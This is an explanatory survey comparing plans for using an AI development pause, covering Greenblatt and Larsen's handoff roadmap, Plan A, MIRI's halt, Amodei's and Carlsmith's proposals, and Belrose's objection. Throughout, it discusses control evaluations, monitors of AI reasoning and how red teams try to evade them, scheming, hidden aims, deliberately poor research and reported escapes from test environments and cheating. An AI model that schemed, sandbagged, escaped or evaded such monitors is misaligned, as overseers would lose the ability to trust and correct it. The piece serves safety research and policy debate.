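| Preparation | AI speeds up the labour in AI research threefold, or can do nearly all of a senior research engineer's job | Develops its methods while models are still fairly safe |
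| Mitigation and elicitation | The company stops making its models more able | Guards against scheming and gets as much safety work as it can out of its AIs |
| Pause | The company hands over to its AIs | Spends most of its lead on making the AIs trustworthy |
| After the handoff | No fixed end | Leaves strategy and further AI development to the AIs |

The first phase is under way and may end soon. OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in August 2026, which is already close to the threefold mark, although an agent's workday is probably worth less than a person's.

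After a handoff, AIs do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt wants the first AIs in this position to be aligned, wise and competent enough that each generation makes the next one more so. Being fairly reliable would not be enough, because if each generation had a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor, a chain of ten would succeed only about 60% of the time.

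By default, Greenblatt and Larsen would pause at the lowest general ability at which a handoff could work. At that level, AIs could take over all of the company's AI research and technical safety work, provided that researchers had first aligned them and improved a few specific skills. Three considerations favour waiting until then:

- More capable AIs do more safety research per month, so a short lead goes further.
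- Researchers can study the same models that will take over, and don't have to guess whether results from weaker ones carry over.
- Pushing further would probably not speed up safety research. Staff would have to hold smarter AIs back until they understood the AIs' work well enough to trust it.

The size of the first benefit is very uncertain. Larsen's 80% range for how much AI would speed up AI research at this point is 5-fold to 100-fold. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.6, a six-month pause would be worth about 16 months of safety research at the normal pace if the speed-up is 5-fold, and about eight years if it is 100-fold. The eight-year figure is probably too high, since he expects safety research to fall further behind once the speed-up passes 15-fold.

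Waiting also means working with AIs that may be scheming and that nobody yet knows how to align. Until the pause, the company relies mainly on control for safety, preventing its AIs from doing serious damage even if they try. If control stops working sooner, the company should consider pausing sooner. It might also slow down early if its security is so bad that rivals advance mostly by stealing its work, because slowing down would then slow them too. It might go past the threshold before handing over if the situation is desperate or if it has an alignment method that clearly works on stronger models.

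The company can't use its whole lead for the pause. Its AIs also need time after the handoff to build safe successors before a rival builds an unsafe AI, or to stop the rival in some other way. A six-month lead therefore leaves less than six months for research.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to manage this badly, probably pushing their models past the thresholds too quickly and never deliberately deciding to hand over. Instead, people would become too slow to follow what the AIs were doing.

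### What the roadmap needs beforehand

The roadmap divides a company's safety effort among six areas:

- control
- misalignment analogies
- getting good safety work out of AIs and finding out whether a handoff would go well
- other science, such as interpretability and the faithfulness of reasoning
- buying more time
- measuring and demonstrating what AIs can do

Some of the added resources would therefore go to work other than alignment research. For example, AIs might help gain time by designing ways for countries to check that others are keeping an agreement, or by helping the government slow down less careful developers. That could help more than extra experiments if it extended a pause from three months to three years.

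Greenblatt's split of effort for the second phase is based on a guess that, by then, control mostly works, nobody has yet caught a released model scheming, and the AIs no longer reason in readable text. In this scenario, researchers have a decoder for that reasoning, but its results are only slightly useful. A company whose models still reasoned in readable text would have to plan its own split.

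Most of the programme relies on three kinds of test. In a control evaluation, a team uses AIs playing the part of a misaligned model to try to get forbidden actions past the company's safeguards. Experiments on misalignment analogies show which methods might prevent or remove scheming. Behavioural tests measure whether AIs that aren't scheming do what people want and do it well. Greenblatt expects that building the test environments could be most of the difficulty for each kind, so a company that started building them on the first day of a pause might spend the whole pause on them.

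Behavioural tests are hardest to build for research that people can't easily check. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest hiding the answer from the AI but not from the examiners:

- Give a model only what people knew in 2005 and see whether it comes up with strategic ideas about AI that look sensible today.
- Ask it to rediscover unpublished results from groups such as ARC.
- Have it design a rocket without any test flights, then build the rocket and launch it.
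- Ask it to predict how a training method will generalize, then run the experiment.
- Mix deliberately misaligned models with normal ones and ask it to tell them apart.

Several of these tests need preparation that money can't speed up much. An unpublished theorem is useful as a test only while it stays out of the training data, so theorists would have to agree to hold some results back. A model with no training data from after 2005 has to be built for the purpose. Training AIs to do well on such tests would also make them more capable in general, so an auditor might count the work as capability research.

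A company can also decide in advance what to do if it catches an AI scheming. Greenblatt and Larsen would reconsider every use of the model, tell the public and keep records that could convince a suspicious outsider. They would also try to keep the AIs from learning about the discovery. They are unsure whether to train away the scheming, because this could teach the model to avoid detection and leave the company with no further examples to study.

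### If the tests fail

Each of the three methods could fail obviously, for example if researchers can't produce a convincing analogy to a schemer. Each could also work too slowly, or fail without anyone noticing. Greenblatt and Larsen say that if a method fails unnoticed, the company is in trouble unless another of its defences works.

If researchers do notice, they would turn to methods they have good reason to trust without testing them on real schemers. Greenblatt's favourite is to make sure that monitors can read all the reasoning an AI needs to scheme. Only a company that still has a capable model whose reasoning is readable can use this fallback.

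The company could also stop improving its models, let rivals overtake it, put all its resources into safety research and give the results away. This would free more resources for alignment than any other option in the roadmap. Greenblatt and Larsen think a company is unlikely to do this, and they doubt that rivals would apply the methods properly.

### A decade under Plan A

Plan A, the main scenario of AI 2040, gives researchers much longer. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, halt it in the mid-2030s when AIs are about as good as the best human experts, and allow superintelligence only in 2040.

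In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. A very capable misaligned AI could hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so developers can't count on noticing each failure and fixing it. He says they will probably also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and some training runs will have to start again with a different design.

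Safer methods may also be slower. Kokotajlo gives the example of a model that reasons in text and is five times less efficient than one that reasons in unreadable internal states. On the same chips, a training run that takes one month for the less readable model would take five months for the one that reasons in text, which is longer than a three-month pause.

In Plan A, the alignment work proceeds in stages:

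1. Developers strengthen control. AIs from several companies watch everything an AI does, while red teams train other AIs to get past the monitors. Each success shows the defenders what to fix.
2. Researchers change how they train models and study the results. They remove training tasks that a model can solve only by cheating, and redesign models to make their reasoning easier to read. The aim is an AI as good as the best human experts that is honest as far as anyone can tell, though possibly not in every future situation.
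3. Companies run enormous numbers of these AIs as alignment researchers.
4. The AI researchers look for designs whose good behaviour people can prove or thoroughly understand, which may no longer be ordinary neural networks.

Kokotajlo thinks a couple of years and a huge investment could complete the second stage. If humans did all the research, he would expect even a decade to be too short. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs working at a hundred times human speed could finish in a few years. At that speed, one of Soares's 25-year serial tasks would take three months if it consisted entirely of thinking. People would still need time to understand the results, which Plan A provides. The governments can extend the halt if the problem remains unsolved in 2040.

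The third stage depends on AIs whose honesty people can't yet guarantee. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that safety at this stage rests on controlling the AIs. They would run in data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. That could stop an AI from escaping but not from deliberately doing poor research, so Alexander would have the AIs work first on making themselves trustworthy enough to do good alignment research.

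Kokotajlo says that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect Plan A to fail before the third stage, because decision-makers would approve AIs that only seemed aligned. This is the most serious doubt about the plan, since extra years help only if researchers can tell real progress from apparent. One of the plan's authors concedes that making AIs good enough at philosophy for a handoff may be very difficult, but hopes that many people will have years to work on this with AIs of about human ability.

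Plan A also can't begin within weeks. Each country would have to find nearly all of the other's chips, and the AI Futures Project thinks finding about 98.5% of them is feasible. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment for checking what happens in each data centre would take one to two years to prepare. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, which would allow some alignment work to start before there was a treaty.

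The plan gives a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He expects that in reality the problem will not be solved in time.

#### More chips or fewer

Plan A restricts new algorithms but lets the world's compute keep growing. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, has suggested restricting compute and letting algorithms improve instead. If the Plan A agreement collapsed, countries would have many more chips than when it began and could race to superintelligence faster. A country that had agreed not to build data centres would first have to build them.

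Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but thinks alignment may need the chips. If a safe method takes ten times the compute, a growing supply could provide that within a year or two, whereas a fixed supply would make progress ten times slower. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that extra chips would help the wrong researchers, because compute is basically useless for theorists such as those at MIRI and will probably remain so for decades. The disagreement is over whether a solution will look more like a compute-intensive training method or a new theory.

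### A halt until people are smarter

MIRI wants a halt that lasts until people can develop superintelligence safely. Under a treaty drafted in 2025 by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead an international halt to further AI progress. Plan S in the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 is a similar proposal. It would let companies keep running existing AIs but not create new ones, so researchers could still study the existing models.

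Carlsmith reports that MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would use a pause to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people could then work on alignment. They think even today's geniuses aren't clever enough to solve it. Yudkowsky has supported interpretability research, however, so the pause need not stop all current work.

A surge of resources under this plan would mainly go to biologists and neuroscientists. Carlsmith expects any method that works on biological brains to take more than a decade. Scientists have to develop and apply the method, and the enhanced people then have to do the research at the speed of human thought. If the enhancement has to happen before birth, the first of these people would be ready for research more than twenty years later.

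Another route is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to preserve the person's abilities and motives. Emulated researchers could run fast and in many copies. Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this, somewhat fewer than worked on technical AI safety in 2025. He thinks a massive increase in staff could make a major difference, though laboratory experiments on brains would remain slow. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that a huge effort that already has powerful AIs to help would take three to five years, which is too long for a company with a lead of a few months.

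Enhancement would also carry risks. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to make the whole population smarter. A Plan A co-author thought this almost impossible within 30 years, and wondered in reply what would happen if exceptionally intelligent children grew up and raced to build superintelligence even faster. Kokotajlo's main objection to Plan S, though, is that countries would not keep to a halt for long enough. He told 80,000 Hours that he might change his mind if Plan S turned out to be more stable than Plan A.

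### Slower progress without a stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes slowing AI development without stopping it. He writes that he used to seek safety mainly by investing in preventing risks, but became convinced over the preceding months that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that this work can keep up. He adds that "we must make wise use of the time we gain."

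Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gives a better idea of what that use would be. He writes that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has also delayed some training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

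Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that he asserts it without arguing for it. If the theory is right, a surge should be fairly easy to absorb. Engineers could clean training data, testers could cover more situations, and interpretability teams could examine every new model for longer. If alignment instead requires ideas that nobody has had yet, carrying out known methods more carefully would not address the main problem.

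Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that one or two years would be enough to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AIs speeding up the research. He thinks many years are necessary. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

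The view of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is closer to Amodei's. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his belief that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they have shared safety standards. Meeting such standards would require agreed tests, which the companies would need to develop first.

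### Carlsmith on the first few years

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, makes a general case for restraint. He argues that in some realistic scenarios, developers need more time to make the next AIs safe than a race allows, and that anyone who accepts this but still rejects any slowdown is in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

Carlsmith weighs the harm from a year of delay against the benefit. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He also puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, at about 0.1%. Even if superintelligence removed both dangers, delay would be worthwhile as long as each year lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy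 to achieve for at least a few years, while researchers make the most obvious improvements.

Preparation affects this calculation. If the field spent the first year of a pause hiring people and building tests, that year would have the same drawbacks as any other but might lower the risk very little. Doing this work before the pause would move the most productive research to its start, when people can be most confident that the agreement will hold.

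Progress in algorithms limits how long a pause can hold. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. If that continued, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in 27 months, and one with a hundredth could in about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, since fewer people would be running experiments, but AI researchers working for the secret project could speed it up again.

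Carlsmith prefers a series of decisions to one long stop. At each level of ability, developers would have to meet a safety standard before going on, and regulators could change the standard if a secret project was catching up. He would use most of the time gained for alignment research by AIs, because human researchers are few and slow. The rules would therefore have to leave enough compute for these AIs and let researchers use models capable enough for the work. A pause that switched off the best models and left the chips idle would prevent this research.

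### Does alignment research need stronger models?

The obvious objection to all of these pauses is that they could deprive alignment researchers of the models they most need to study. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued this in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She wrote that researchers learn by trying methods on real models and seeing what goes wrong. Before capable language models existed, she wrote, they had to rely largely on theory, and much of that work turned out badly. She argued that a pause would hold them back in a similar way.

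The same worry came up in 2026, after the escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic led to more calls for a pause. A LessWrong writer proposed slowing AI development so that as much progress as was made in 2025 would take five to ten years. Researchers would keep getting new models to study, and nobody would have to choose the right moment to start or end a pause.

Over three months, this slowdown would hardly differ from a pause, because models would improve only about as much as they did in 9 to 18 days of 2025. The choice between them matters more over a decade, when the slowdown would allow one or two years of progress at the 2025 rate.

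Readers replied that hardly anyone has tried to solve alignment through theory, so it is too early to say that researchers need stronger models. If researchers found during a pause that they did need them, developers could resume slowly. Another reader suggested stopping until scientists broadly agreed that they understood the most capable models, then taking one step forward and stopping again. This suggestion is close to Carlsmith's proposal and would meet Belrose's objection if governments could agree on when to take each step, which may be harder than agreeing to stop.

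Supporters of a slowdown also ask how anyone would know when it was safe to end a pause. One reader answered that the question is equally hard for people who want to continue, because building a stronger model shows only whether they have survived it. But a stronger model can also show whether a method has stopped working, as GPT-6 Astra did when its short chains of thought made it harder to monitor. Researchers can learn this from one new model, but they may need years to understand what they have found.

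Today's models also offer much more to study than those of 2023. Researchers still don't know why Astra became so much better at controlling its written reasoning, or why cheating rates differ so widely between models from the same company. They could spend a long pause on such questions without training more capable models. They would need access to the best existing models, including unreleased ones, and could lose that access if a company locked those models away for safety.

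How far Belrose's objection applies depends on the kind of research:

- **Theory** needs stronger models least. ARC's conjectures about random networks are the same whichever model is the latest, and existing AIs can already help to prove them.
- **Training experiments, control and test environments** can absorb years of work on current models. Researchers would still have to repeat the important results on each stronger model before relying on them.
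- **Interpretability** has many unanswered questions about today's models. Its methods may need rebuilding if later models think without text.
- **Debate** is more exposed, because obfuscated arguments may not appear until debaters improve.
- **Natural scheming** is where the objection is strongest. If current models don't scheme in a lasting way, researchers have only imitations to study.

Today's AI agents are weak at open-ended research, so a company that paused now would have less help with conceptual work than one that waited. This is a major reason Greenblatt and Larsen propose a late pause. Critics reply that an AI able to do the hardest parts of alignment research will already be too dangerous to trust. If they are right, waiting for AIs that are better at research doesn't help. The best time to pause depends heavily on whether AIs become useful for conceptual work before they can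 scheme successfully, which nobody has measured.

### The plans compared

Some entries in the last column are inferences from how each plan is meant to work.

| Plan | Time assumed | Resources assumed | First projects | What must be ready on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap | Most of a lead of 1–12 months | One company's chips and staff, and AIs able to do all of its research | Testing for scheming, improving AIs' work on hard-to-check research, preparing a handoff | Working control, test environments, unused tests, secure model weights |
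| Plan A | More than a decade, with room to extend | Cooperation between the United States and China, growing compute, later up to billions of AI researchers | Monitoring by several companies' AIs, cleaner training data, more readable models | A register of chips, equipment to verify their use, rules for publishing research |
| MIRI's halt | Probably decades | International enforcement, biologists and neuroscientists | Enhancing human intelligence | A treaty, a way to find and monitor chips, research programmes in biology |
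| Amodei's slower pace | No fixed period | Companies' safety teams, outside evaluators, legislation | More careful training, looking inside models, testing | Risk assessments, auditors with access, rules for holding a model back |
| Carlsmith's restraint | At least a few years, in stages | Compute and capable AIs for alignment research | Alignment research by AIs | AI researchers that are safe enough to use, standards for moving to the next stage |
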